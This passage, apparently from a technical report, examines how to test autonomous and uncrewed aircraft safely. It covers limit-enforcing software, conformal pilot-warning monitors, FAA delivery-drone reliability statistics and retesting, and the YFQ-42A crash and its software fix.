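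| All three | Made repeated attempts, including one test lasting 10 minutes | The jet stayed above the floor and inside the geofence, with small load factor overshoots |

The developers report success on all 14 test points. They plot the aircraft's position against the limits but do not state the smallest margins numerically. The first author, Andrew Singletary, also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products. Even so, deliberately trying to cross a boundary is a sensible way to test the software, as it was at Eglin.

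The load factor overshoots were breaches. They happened because Guardrails limited the command, much as the XQ-58A's limiters did, and assumed that the jet's response would never exceed the command, but the real controls behaved in a more complicated way. The extra load did no harm because an F-16 can withstand far more than 4 g. If the team had set the limit at the jet's actual strength, the overshoots would have overstressed it.

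The developers suggest either allowing a margin below the limit or using a more accurate model of the controls. If the load can overshoot by 0.3 g, for example, the software could cap the command at 3.7 g. The developers do not report a repeat flight with either correction. They also do not say how large an overshoot would have counted as a failure, so their perfect score depends partly on a tolerance that readers cannot check.

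Limits can also conflict with one another, which testing each limit separately would not reveal. In one of the combined tests, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the geofence. At that angle, an aircraft needs 3.9 g to hold its height, so a 4 g limit leaves almost nothing for stopping a descent. If the aircraft is also sinking towards the floor, it has to reduce its bank before it can pull up properly, which takes it closer to the geofence.

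The bouncing near the altitude limits came from the way Guardrails shares control. As the jet neared a limit, the software took a larger share of control and pushed the jet back. Its share then shrank, and the pilot flew towards the limit again. The developers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the software more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. They also found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the floor, which reduces the airspace an agent can use.

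In some tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, and the developers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. A jet can therefore stay within all three of the software's limits while approaching a danger they don't cover, such as a stall, and a team that counted only breaches of those limits would pass the flight.

### An autonomous agent in HAVE HOLIDAYS

Using a human pilot was sensible for a first test, because the pilot could push against one limit at a time and stop if the jet responded badly. But the flights do not show how an AI agent would behave with Guardrails. An agent may reverse its commands several times a second, which would exhaust a person. It may also have learned in simulation that a given command always produces the same turn, and respond with a stronger command when the software weakens the first one. The bouncing, which was gentle with a pilot,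 could then become violent.

The HAVE HOLIDAYS tests in April 2026 did use an autonomous agent. According to Kohler, the team installed one from an outside developer on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits that users set. An Air Force photograph shows two members of the test team after a mission on 29 April, according to its caption.

AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* gives the same outline and reports that the programme also tested extra computing hardware to process sensor data. Neither account identifies the method behind the safety rules, so the rules may or may not be a version of Guardrails. Neither gives margins, breaches or pass marks, or reports whether the agent ever pushed against a limit.

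Kohler describes HAVE HOLIDAYS mainly as a way to reduce the risk of combining new parts on the jet, so success could mean only that the agent and the safety rules ran together on the same computer. To show that the rules can protect an aircraft from an agent, the team would need to report how often the agent gave unsafe commands, how the software changed them, and how close the aircraft came to each limit.

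### Warning a pilot before a limit is broken

A third approach warns the pilot to abort but does not act on the controls. Feldman, Harp and colleagues developed it for aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, which is often the reason for a test flight (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, 2025). Members of the Air Force's Test Pilot School supplied the flight model.

The researchers simulated a manoeuvre called a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Each simulated aircraft had slightly different characteristics. A flight counted as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The team kept simulating until it had 50 unsafe flights, and the number of safe flights varied.

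For each unsafe flight, the researchers took the data from 0.25 seconds before the limit. One part of the software learned to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three readings. Another part compares that prediction with the stored examples:

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

"Distance" here means how much two sets of readings differ, not how far apart two aircraft are. A low score means the flight looks more like the ones that became unsafe.

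The next step, calibration, sets how low a score must be to trigger a warning. The software scores each of the 50 unsafe examples against the rest, as if it were a new flight, and ranks the scores from lowest to highest. If the team will accept missing 10% of unsafe flights, it sets the warning threshold at the 46th score. Any later flight that scores at or below the threshold triggers a warning.

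The guarantee holds because a new unsafe flight's score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places among the 50 existing scores. The software misses the flight only if its score falls in one of the five places above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 51, or 9.8%, which is within the 10% the team accepted.

With 50 unsafe examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. Guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 examples, and 0.1% takes at least 999. Simulation can easily produce that many, but no test team would fly a real aircraft unsafely 999 times to collect them.

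The percentage applies only to flights that become unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 flights would break the limit, a 10% miss rate means the software fails to warn in time on about five of them. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A monitor that warned on every flight would never miss an unsafe one, so the researchers also measured how often the software gave no warning on safe flights.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the real flight must be like another random draw from the same set of simulated flights. If the simulator assumes that the rudder is weaker than it is, this condition fails and the true miss rate could be well above 10%. Retraining an agent can also break the condition, because the new version may approach a limit in ways that the stored examples do not include. A team would then have to recalibrate the monitor as part of its regression testing.

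Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from 10 different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The miss rate stayed below the promised maximum. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives, including one that tracked the current sideways acceleration. It did not beat the fourth, which predicted the sideways acceleration a quarter of a second ahead and compared it with the known limit.

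That result suggests that a team with a simple numerical limit may not need the more elaborate comparison with stored flights. The method is more promising where the aircraft cannot calculate the danger as a single number in flight, as with structural stress or the point at which an experienced pilot would take over. The researchers have not yet tested it on such cases or on a real aircraft.

The warning also comes only a quarter of a second ahead, which is about how long an alert person needs to react to an expected signal, so the aircraft would have no time to respond. A longer warning would help, but predictions become less accurate further ahead. At its current length, the warning would be more useful for triggering an automatic safety trip than for telling a pilot to abort.

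### Has the aircraft passed, or has the agent failed?

Suppose an agent dives towards an altitude floor and limit-enforcing software levels the aircraft 200 feet above it. The aircraft has met the safety criterion, even though the agent was flying it towards a violation.

The argument for passing the agent is strongest if the software will always be on board, because people near the aircraft depend on what the aircraft does, not on what the agent commanded. Counting every intervention as a failure could also be unfair, because software such as Guardrails may act well before the limit. An agent that would have levelled out on its own 300 feet above the floor could fail only because the software intervened first. Developers might then train the agent to stay so far from every limit that it could no longer do its job.

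The argument for failing the agent is that the software may have gaps, as with the rapid losses of speed, and that the agent may later fly an aircraft without the software. An agent trained with the software on may never learn to avoid the limit, because it never experiences the consequences of exceeding it.

Frequent interventions also increase the risk, even if the software is very reliable. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 times that it has to intervene. An agent that needs it once every 10 flights would break a limit about once in 10,000 flights, while one that needs it 10 times per flight would do so about once in 100. A short test campaign could end without either agent breaking a limit.

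Recording both results avoids having to choose between these arguments, and it shows the team what to correct.

| Did the aircraft stay within the limit? | Would the agent's own commands have kept it there? | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless the software intervened needlessly |
| Yes | No | The agent |
| No | Yes | The software, or whatever else pushed the aircraft past the limit |
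| No | No | The agent and the software |

The third row matters because the protection itself can cause a failure. If the mixed commands make an aircraft bounce through a floor that the agent would have stayed above, retraining the agent is the wrong remedy.

To fill in the middle column, a team needs to record what the agent commanded, what the software sent and what the aircraft did. This is practical, since the Guardrails team recorded all three for load factor. The team filling in the column also has to define what counts as an intervention. The Guardrails software keeps a tiny share of control even far from a limit, so by a literal definition it is always intervening. A more useful rule might count only the occasions when the software changes the load factor command by more than half a g for at least a second.

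The commands alone do not show what the agent would have done next. To find out, testers can continue the flight in a simulator or run the protection without connecting it to the controls, as NASA did at first with its onboard monitors. Have Raider, an earlier programme on the X-62A, did the same with its automatic collision-avoidance system, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The system only recorded when it would have acted, and a human safety pilot provided the main protection. This gives a clearer view of the agent's behaviour but removes an automatic safeguard, so it suits flights with virtual traffic and plenty of height better than close passes with a crewed jet.

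The two results can also lead to different decisions. If the aircraft passed and the agent failed, a team could reasonably repeat the same test point with the same protection to collect more data. The team should not move closer to the floor, or switch the protection off, until engineers have corrected the agent and it has passed a retest. The protection's settings have to stay the same for that retest, because raising γ would allow faster descents and so reduce the number of interventions even if the agent dived at the floor as before.

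## Delivery drone certification and the arithmetic of retesting

A retest is convincing only if an aircraft that still had the fault would be unlikely to pass it. Testers can calculate how many flights or hours such a retest needs. This calculation matters a great deal when the FAA certifies small delivery drones, because manufacturers show that these drones are reliable mainly by flying them for many hours without a failure.

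The Matternet M2, a 29-pound battery-powered drone for carrying medical supplies, was the first delivery drone to be certified. It can carry up to 2 kilograms and has a range of 20 kilometres (O'Connor, *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*). Matternet applied in May 2018 for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. In May 2020 the company announced that it could begin the FAA's durability and reliability testing (Matternet, 2020), and on 7 September 2022 it announced the certificate (Matternet, 2022).

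For a crewed aircraft, the FAA traditionally checks the design component by component. In durability and reliability testing, it instead judges a small drone as a whole, software included, by how it flies. The European Union's aviation regulator suggested that the FAA also require a structured process for developing critical software. The FAA declined, saying that successful tests would give enough confidence in a low-risk drone. The flight hours therefore have to provide much of the evidence that the software is safe.

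In this scheme, a low-risk drone flies no higher than 400 feet, stays away from open-air crowds and has no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. The M2 has about 1,950 foot-pounds at its top cruising speed of 39 knots.

### Four events that fail the test

The criteria proposed for the M2 in the Federal Register (2020) list four events that must not happen during the reliability flights. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone keep the same list and define two of the terms. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) explains a third, loss of containment.

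| Event | What it covers | How it could happen without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of flight | The drone cannot complete its flight as planned, for example because of a collision or a severe loss of altitude | It drops steeply over an empty field, then recovers |
| Loss of control | The drone departs from controlled flight, for example by spinning | It spins briefly at a safe height |
| Loss of containment | The drone strays appreciably from its flight path or operating area | It crosses an empty car park and comes back |
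| Emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area | The drone comes down somewhere the operator has not set aside for recovery | It lands gently in a deserted park |

None of the four requires injury or damage. The FAA's definitions give no distance at which a drone has lost containment, and neither does ASTM's term "appreciable". An applicant could base that distance on the drone's position error and the room it needs to turn, as in the boundary calculations for TACE.

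A drone that loses its radio link must immediately carry out a preset response, such as circling or landing. The FAA told the Air Line Pilots Association that a drone that did not do so in testing would fail for loss of containment. The association also wanted the FAA to require automatic geofencing, but the FAA left it optional because there are other ways to keep a drone inside its area.

The rule on emergency landings was more contentious. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, pointed out that some drones monitor their own health and land early to avoid losing control. It argued that landing somewhere safe should not invalidate the test. The FAA replied that any emergency or unplanned landing outside a designated area would count as a failure.

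The coalition's concern was reasonable, because penalising early landings could encourage a developer to keep a malfunctioning drone in the air. But a drone that selects its own landing site may come down beside people who had no warning, as the autonomous helicopter nearly did at Quantico. A manufacturer can reduce this conflict by designating more recovery areas along the route, so that a drone landing early can usually reach one.

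Besides the reliability flights, which measure how often the drone has a fault, a separate set of tests measures how safely it handles one. The applicant deliberately disables equipment that is likely to fail, such as a motor, the radio link or GPS. The drone may land early, and it fails the test only if it loses control or containment.

The reliability flights must also be realistic. They must include the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions that the drone will meet in service, with each pilot supervising as many drones as the manufacturer wants approved, up to 20. The pilots must not need exceptional skill, and mechanics may not do more maintenance than the manual prescribes.

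### How many hours without a failure

The published criteria do not give a number of hours. Each applicant and the FAA agree on a method of showing compliance in a document called an issue paper, and the number depends on where and how the drone will fly. The FAA says, for example, that a drone doing farm work in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city.

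The FAA first proposed to base the testing on population density, but dropped the idea because density can be a poor guide to how many people a drone flies over. A drone crossing a city might follow a strip of parkland, while an industrial area with few residents may be crowded during working hours. The change was sensible, but it came when companies were already going through certification. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a university study sponsored by the FAA, found that the change made budgets and test plans harder to draft. An early estimate for the whole process was 90 days. After two and a half years, the researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached the main flight tests.

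Without the M2's number, outsiders cannot tell how reliable it had to be. They can still work out what a given number of hours would prove. Suppose a drone fails at random at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is:

chance of no failures = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, a drone with an unacceptable failure rate should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If C is the confidence required, then e^(−λT) must equal 1 − C, which gives:

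T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

If the highest acceptable rate is one failure per 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the drone must fly about 3,000 hours without a failure. At 39 knots, the M2 covers its full 20 kilometres in about 17 minutes, so 3,000 hours would take nearly 11,000 full-length flights. ASTM requires at least three test aircraft. Three drones each flying eight hours a day would need 125 days.

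The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a drone that passes is good enough. That chance also depends on how good the drone was likely to be before the test. If nearly all of a company's earlier designs were poor, a larger share of its passes will be due to luck.

Even a drone that fails only once in 10,000 hours, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 hours. A team could allow one failure and fly for longer. At a failure rate of λ, the chance of no more than one failure in T hours is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.74. The table shows the effect for a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours and 95% confidence.

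| Failures allowed | Hours required | Chance that a drone ten times better than required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 97% |

All three tests are equally likely to fail a drone that only just reaches the unacceptable rate. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good drone, but they require more flying. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA answered that none would be, which corresponds to the top row.

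The calculation assumes that the failure rate doesn't change with age. Flying three drones for 1,000 hours each may reveal nothing about a motor that wears out at 1,500 hours. The FAA addresses ageing in the drone's structure separately, by requiring a fatigue test and a life limit.

One failure per 1,000 hours also means more frequent failures for a fleet than for a single drone. A company with 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would expect a failure every two days. Most might be harmless excursions or landings in the wrong place, but whether they stayed harmless would depend on luck and the route.

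### Starting again after a failure

The Small UAV Coalition asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after a single failure. It wanted applicants to have the option of finding the cause and showing that a correction would prevent a recurrence. Another commenter asked the FAA to require fewer flight hours from applicants who could supply a reliability analysis.

The FAA added neither option to the criteria. It replied that it intended applicants to prove the drone by successfully accumulating flight hours, and that it did not intend to require analysis. It left the details to each applicant's agreed method. The public rule therefore clearly requires the qualifying hours to contain no failures, but it does not specify whether applicants can keep any hours flown before a failure.

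Restarting the test can be the easiest policy to meet, even though it sounds like the strictest. Suppose a drone fails after 500 hours and nobody changes it. If the team counts the failure, it needs about 4,740 hours in total, or 4,240 more. If it restarts, it needs only 3,000 more, because it is discarding the evidence against the drone. Restarting takes longer only when the failure comes after about 1,750 hours.

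Restarting the tests is fair if engineers have corrected the drone, since the failure then occurred in an older design. The team should be able to say what it changed and why that should prevent the failure. If the team cannot find a cause, it has no good reason to treat the next flight as the first of a new design.

A team also cannot choose the longer test after seeing a failure in the shorter one and still claim 95% confidence. If it would have stopped after 3,000 hours without a failure, but extends the test to 4,740 hours when there is one, an unacceptable drone has two ways to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The increase is small, but it grows if the team extends the test again after the next failure.

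Once an aircraft has begun testing to meet the requirement, the Federal Register notice requires the applicant to report all the aircraft's flights, so a company cannot leave out the flight on which that drone wandered off. The rule does not cover development flights made before formal testing. ASTM's practice also calls for applicants to document every anomaly and in-flight failure, including those that do not cause the aircraft to fail the test.

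### When old hours still count

A correction changes the drone's design, so hours flown before it may no longer be evidence about the corrected drone. ASTM avoids this problem by requiring applicants to finish developing the drone before the reliability flights begin, keep its hardware and software the same throughout, and explain in the final report how they did so.

This makes the statistics simple but can discourage improvement. The European regulator pointed out to the FAA that requiring many test hours would limit changes to the design. A company that has flown 2,900 hours without a failure has a strong incentive to postpone a useful software correction until after certification. The FAA's ordinary rules for changing certified designs then apply, though in 2022 the agency was still developing procedures for applying them to drones certified this way.

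If a team changes the software partway through testing, it can reasonably keep the earlier hours only as evidence about failures that the change could not affect. Suppose a drone flies 2,000 clean hours, its developers rewrite the software that chooses a landing spot, and it flies another 1,000 clean hours. The team may be able to count all 3,000 hours towards battery reliability. For landings in the wrong place, it can count only the last 1,000, which support a claim of at most one failure in about 330 hours.

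Even the battery's test hours need checking. If the new software makes the drone hover longer while it looks for a place to land, the drone will draw more power, and the old hours will no longer represent how the battery is used in service. The team has to compare the commands each version gives in flight as well as the code.

Old evidence is harder to separate from new when a neural network controls the whole flight. Retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere, so it is safest to assume that the count returns to zero for every failure the network could cause. If engineers retrained an agent every night, as they sometimes did on the X-62A, no single version would reach 3,000 hours.

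The FAA's software rules require applicants to test all software that could affect safety, track every change to it, and record defects. With these records, a team can tell which version flew each hour and later decide which hours to keep, rather than having to discard them all.

### Twenty clean flights after a repair

After correcting a particular fault, a team usually counts flights rather than hours. If the fault still appears in a fraction p of flights, the chance of n clean flights in a row is:

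chance of passing by luck = (1 − p)^n

Suppose the drone still turns too late in 5% of flights after the repair. A retest of 20 flights would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of showing no late turns, which would wrongly suggest that the fault was gone. The team needs 59 clean flights to bring that chance below 5%.

Twenty clean flights after a repair can be good evidence that the repair helped, but they don't show that the fault is now rare. If the fault appeared in 20% of flights before the repair, the chance of 20 clean flights with no improvement would be only about 1%. But 20 clean flights rule out only fault rates above about 14%. Anyone who reports that a retest "confirmed the fix" should say whether they mean that the fault is less frequent or that it is rare.

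The acceptable rate depends on what the fault could cause. Turning back a little late inside a wide margin might be tolerable in 5% of flights, but swerving towards a crewed aircraft would not be. To show that a swerve happens in fewer than one flight in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 flights without one. The agents on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts in the HAVE HEAT campaign. Even if a single version had flown all 27 without a fault, that would have ruled out only fault rates above about 10%.

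The flights also have to include the conditions in which the fault can appear. If the drone turns late only in a strong tailwind, which it meets on one flight in ten, 59 ordinary flights will include about six in which the fault could appear. The team should fly all 59 in a strong tailwind, or plan for about 590 ordinary flights.

Finally, the formula treats each flight as an independent sample of the conditions the drone will face. Conventional software that flies the same route in the same wind 59 times will probably do the same thing each time, so the team will learn little after the first flight. The team needs to vary the wind, weight, speed and direction of approach within the range in which the fault could occur.

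### Trying until something passes

Suppose a team runs a 20-flight retest, sees the fault, adjusts the software and tries again. If no adjustment works and the fault still occurs in 5% of flights, each attempt has a 36% chance of passing. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 74% with three attempts and nearly 99% with ten. The final report might describe 20 clean flights in each case, but they are much weaker evidence if nine failed attempts came before them.

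The same thing can happen with longer tests. A drone that fails once per 1,000 hours will eventually fly 3,000 hours without a failure if its owner keeps restarting the count. On average, this takes about 19,000 hours and 19 failures. Few companies could afford that many real flights, but a team testing in simulation could do it overnight without anyone intending to cheat.

Fly-fix-fly depends on repeated attempts, so forbidding them would be a mistake, but a team can make each attempt harder to pass by luck. If it decides beforehand to allow up to three attempts, it can require 80 clean flights in each, which keeps the total chance of passing a drone with a 5% fault rate to about 5%. It should also report every attempt, because a reader who knows that the tenth version passed after nine had failed will want to see what was different about it.

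### What simulation can add

A simulator can fly 3,000 hours in an afternoon, but those hours cannot replace real ones, because the FAA's criteria require applicants to demonstrate durability and reliability by flight test. There is a good statistical reason for this requirement, since simulated hours without a failure show that a drone rarely fails in service only if the simulator includes the causes of real failures and represents how often they arise.

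Suppose a drone fails once per 1,000 hours, and the simulator reproduces the causes of four-fifths of those failures. Engineers use it to find and correct all of those causes. The drone now fails once per 5,000 hours, but the simulator will show no failures, however long it runs. The team would need about 15,000 flight hours without a failure to show that the remaining rate is no higher than one per 5,000 hours.

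Simulation is more useful for choosing which conditions to test in real flights. Suppose it shows that the drone is likely to leave its area only when a strong gust coincides with a weak GPS signal, and that the two coincide on one flight in 1,000. The team could create those conditions on 59 real flights. If the drone stayed in its area every time, the team could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 5% of such encounters, or one in 20,000 flights overall. The team would need about 60,000 ordinary flights to support the same claim.

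That saving assumes that the combination occurs on only one flight in 1,000 and that no other conditions cause the same failure. The team can check the first assumption against weather and GPS records. The second is harder to check, so some flights should still follow ordinary routes in ordinary conditions, where a failure that nobody simulated might appear.

Simulated hours deserve less weight if the drone flew differently from the simulator's prediction and nobody can explain why, even if nothing went wrong on the flight.

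### Approval under the proposed Part 108

The FAA has continued to write separate criteria for individual drones, and published final criteria for Wing's Hummingbird in January 2024 (FAA, 2024). In August 2025 the agency proposed a more general route, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that a drone met technical standards the FAA had accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. Operators would work under a permit or certificate rather than an individual waiver.

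The number of clean hours needed to support a given failure rate would be the same under either system, but shared standards could make the pass mark clearer. One commenter on the Amazon criteria asked the FAA to explain how it related hours to the operating environment, so that all applicants would be treated equally. A published standard could explain this to every applicant, which an issue paper agreed with one company does not do.

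The disadvantage is that the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from a pass, would judge more of its own results. Rules about reporting every flight and every failed attempt would then matter more, because an FAA official who saw only the last 3,000 clean hours could not tell whether the manufacturer had fixed the problem or just kept restarting the test.

The FAA took comments on the proposal until October 2025, and the system of waivers and exemptions that GAO described was still in place in February 2026. A final rule can differ from its proposal in ways that affect testing, as Amazon found when the FAA dropped population density as the basis for its flight hours.

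## The YFQ-42A crash and its return to flight

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. Testers had to find the cause and decide when YFQ-42A flights could resume, whereas testers in the earlier cases had to work out whether a flight that ended safely had been unsafe.

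General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A are the two designs in the first batch of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), semi-autonomous drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. Both first flew in 2025. The Y marks them as prototypes of the production FQ-42 and FQ-44. Molinelli (2026) called the crash the first known flight accident involving either prototype in *General Atomics’ YFQ-42A CCA resumes flying testing*.

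### Six weeks without flying

The crash happened at about 1 p.m. on a Monday. General Atomics paused its flight tests and began looking for the cause, according to Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*. The company and the Air Force then reviewed the accident together.

They concluded that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. General Atomics announced on 21 May, in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), that engineers had changed the software. Flights had resumed the day before, 44 days after the crash, a company spokesman said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

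General Atomics said that "technical authorities", whom it did not name, endorsed the software changes after a stringent evaluation. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchasing of fighters and advanced aircraft, said that "we" had cleared the YFQ-42A to return to flight, so the Air Force took part in the decision. Neither Helfrich nor the company said which official signed the approval or what standard the new software had to meet.

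### Why an autopilot needs the right weight and balance

Neither the company nor the Air Force has said how large the error was, in which direction, or how it caused the crash. Such an error can be dangerous for reasons of basic physics.

An aircraft has to fly fast enough for its wings to support its weight. Its minimum speed in level flight is:

minimum speed = √(2W / (ρSC))

W is the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area, and C the wing's maximum lift coefficient, which measures how much lift its shape can produce. Suppose an autopilot calculates that a jet weighs 10,000 pounds and has a minimum flying speed of 120 knots. It lifts off at 132 knots to leave a 10% margin. If the jet actually weighs 12,000 pounds, its minimum speed is about 131 knots, so almost no margin remains.

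The centre of gravity affects how strongly an aircraft responds to its controls. In a stable aircraft it lies ahead of the neutral point, and the control movement needed to raise the nose is roughly proportional to the distance between the two. If an autopilot assumes a distance of 12 inches when the real one is 6, it will move the controls about twice as far as it should, and the nose will rise too sharply. The autopilot can partly correct this once its sensors detect the error, but just after takeoff the aircraft has little height or speed to spare.

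A test team can look for this kind of fault before takeoff by using scales under the wheels to measure the jet's weight and centre of gravity, then comparing the results with the autopilot's figures. If the team allowed a weight difference of up to 200 pounds, the jet in the example would exceed that limit by 1,800 pounds and fail while still parked. It should also fail if it takes off with the wrong figures and happens to fly safely. General Atomics has not said what comparisons it made before 6 April.

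General Atomics president David Alexander traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The company's other drones have flown more than nine million hours, but they did not use this autopilot, so those hours provide little evidence of its reliability.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

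The Air Force divides the software on these drones into two layers. Flight autonomy handles the basics of flying and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a human's general instructions, for example by choosing a manoeuvre, and passes commands to the flight software. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that works out how to use the drones, described mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Mission autonomy is the layer closest to the agent in the earlier cases.

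Anduril demonstrated the division on 24 February 2026. A YFQ-44A took off and flew to a preset location, where mission software from Shield AI took over and flew a series of test points. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's mission software, repeated the test points and landed. General Atomics had flown its first mission autonomy test earlier that month. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), an operator on the ground sent commands for more than four hours to a YFQ-42A running software from Collins Aerospace.

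| | Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Keep the aircraft flying and carry out commands | Choose actions that fulfil a human's instructions |
| Example of a fault | Lifting off too slowly for the aircraft's weight | Turning towards a crewed jet to reach a target sooner |
| Part in the April crash | The autopilot made the error | None reported |

The autopilot that failed is part of flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The investigators blamed a wrong calculation of two physical quantities. They did not report that an agent had chosen a dangerous manoeuvre, decided too slowly or misunderstood an instruction. The crash is therefore not evidence that AI makes either good or bad decisions in flight.

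Some early coverage blurred this distinction. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, said the crash had triggered an investigation into the AI system's malfunction. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and its reasoning relies on the drone's general use of AI. Anyone using such a database to count failures of AI judgement should check which layer of software failed.

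The Air Force separates mission software from flight software partly so that developers can update mission software often without endangering the aircraft's basic airworthiness. This sensible arrangement resembles the X-62A's, where engineers replaced agents overnight and left the safety trips unchanged. But the separation does not correct errors in the flight software, and even sound flight software can accurately carry out a bad command, such as one to fly too close to another aircraft.

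The layers can also affect each other. Suppose a drone's wings can safely produce 60,000 pounds of lift. If the drone weighs 10,000 pounds it can pull 6 g, but at 12,000 pounds it can pull only 5 g. If the flight software uses the wrong weight, it may allow a turn that overloads the aircraft, even though the mission software requested a manoeuvre that should have been safe. Testers who saw only the overload could easily blame the wrong layer.

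### What is public about the correction

Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has published which checks they repeated after changing the autopilot. They have not released the number of simulated takeoffs, the fuel and weapon loads tested, or any results from ground runs or flights. General Atomics said that ground testing continued during the pause, but described it as part of the wider programme and did not say whether any of it tested the correction.

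They have also reported no earlier warning signs. Before the crash, YFQ-42As had made automatic takeoffs and landings at the push of a button. Those flights show that the aircraft could take off, but not whether the autopilot had calculated the weight and balance correctly each time. Outsiders can't tell whether there were any warning signs for testers to miss.

Such a correction may require different evidence from a retrained neural network. If the autopilot's calculation is conventional software, repeated takeoffs with the same load would add little evidence. Engineers could reproduce the error from the accident flight's data, as Lockheed Martin does with its agents' faults, and then run the new version on the same data. They could also run the calculation for every permitted combination of fuel and weapons, and check a sample of the results by weighing the aircraft. They would still need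 a flight test to show that the aircraft responded as predicted.

Helfrich argued that the crash supported the Air Force's approach. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he said that the service was accepting risk in testing instead of in operations, and that the programme was "set up to learn". His argument has some merit, because losing a prototype with nobody on board is much better than discovering the same fault when squadrons depend on the aircraft.

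However, his argument only justifies risks that testing has to take, and engineers may have been able to find an error in weight and balance on the ground. He also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", but nobody has said what was demanding about this takeoff. Without knowing that, it is impossible to tell whether the loss was an avoidable accident or the result of a reasonable risk taken to learn something new.

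McDonald reported in *USAF awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A Dark Merlin* that General Atomics announced its production contract on 17 June, four weeks after flights resumed. The Air Force therefore ordered the aircraft after at most four weeks of flying on the corrected autopilot. The timing doesn't show that anyone rushed the approval, but a published account of the retest would help outsiders judge whether that was enough flying.

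### The YFQ-44A kept flying

The pause applied only to General Atomics' aircraft. In the same week as the crash, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which Jensen commands, flew several sorties with Anduril's YFQ-44A from Edwards. Ordinary airmen, instead of engineers or test pilots, ran the flights and practised the procedures for operating the drone away from a large base.

Because it had two designs, the Air Force could keep learning about these procedures without rushing the YFQ-42A back into the air. But flights by the other design could not test the correction to the YFQ-42A's autopilot. Helfrich's statement that overall progress "never missed a beat" is therefore more about the programme's schedule than the YFQ-42A's safety.

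In June the Air Force chose both designs for engineering and manufacturing development, the stage in which a prototype becomes a finished product. In July the unit held a second exercise with the YFQ-44A at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, with several sorties a day, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command’s EOU Featured Multiple*. The drones flew alongside crewed aircraft in the local airspace. Airmen loaded them with inert AIM-120 air-to-air missiles, as Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports.

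The Air Force's operational test centre collected data during the exercise at Creech under a new, faster process. The centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that such exercises could supply evidence for fielding decisions well before the normal process would. Exercises can also reveal problems that specialists at a test base might miss, such as a refuelling step that tired airmen get wrong. But as with Ikhana's flight without a chase aircraft, routine sorties give little evidence of how a drone handles a close encounter.

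### Flying with crewed fighters in autumn 2026

The tests became more demanding in the autumn. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported on 14 September that the YFQ-44A had flown with F-35 fighters while Anduril worked towards fully demonstrating teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A drone flying alongside another jet mainly has to keep its distance and follow a predictable path, but as a teammate it must also choose manoeuvres while keeping that distance.

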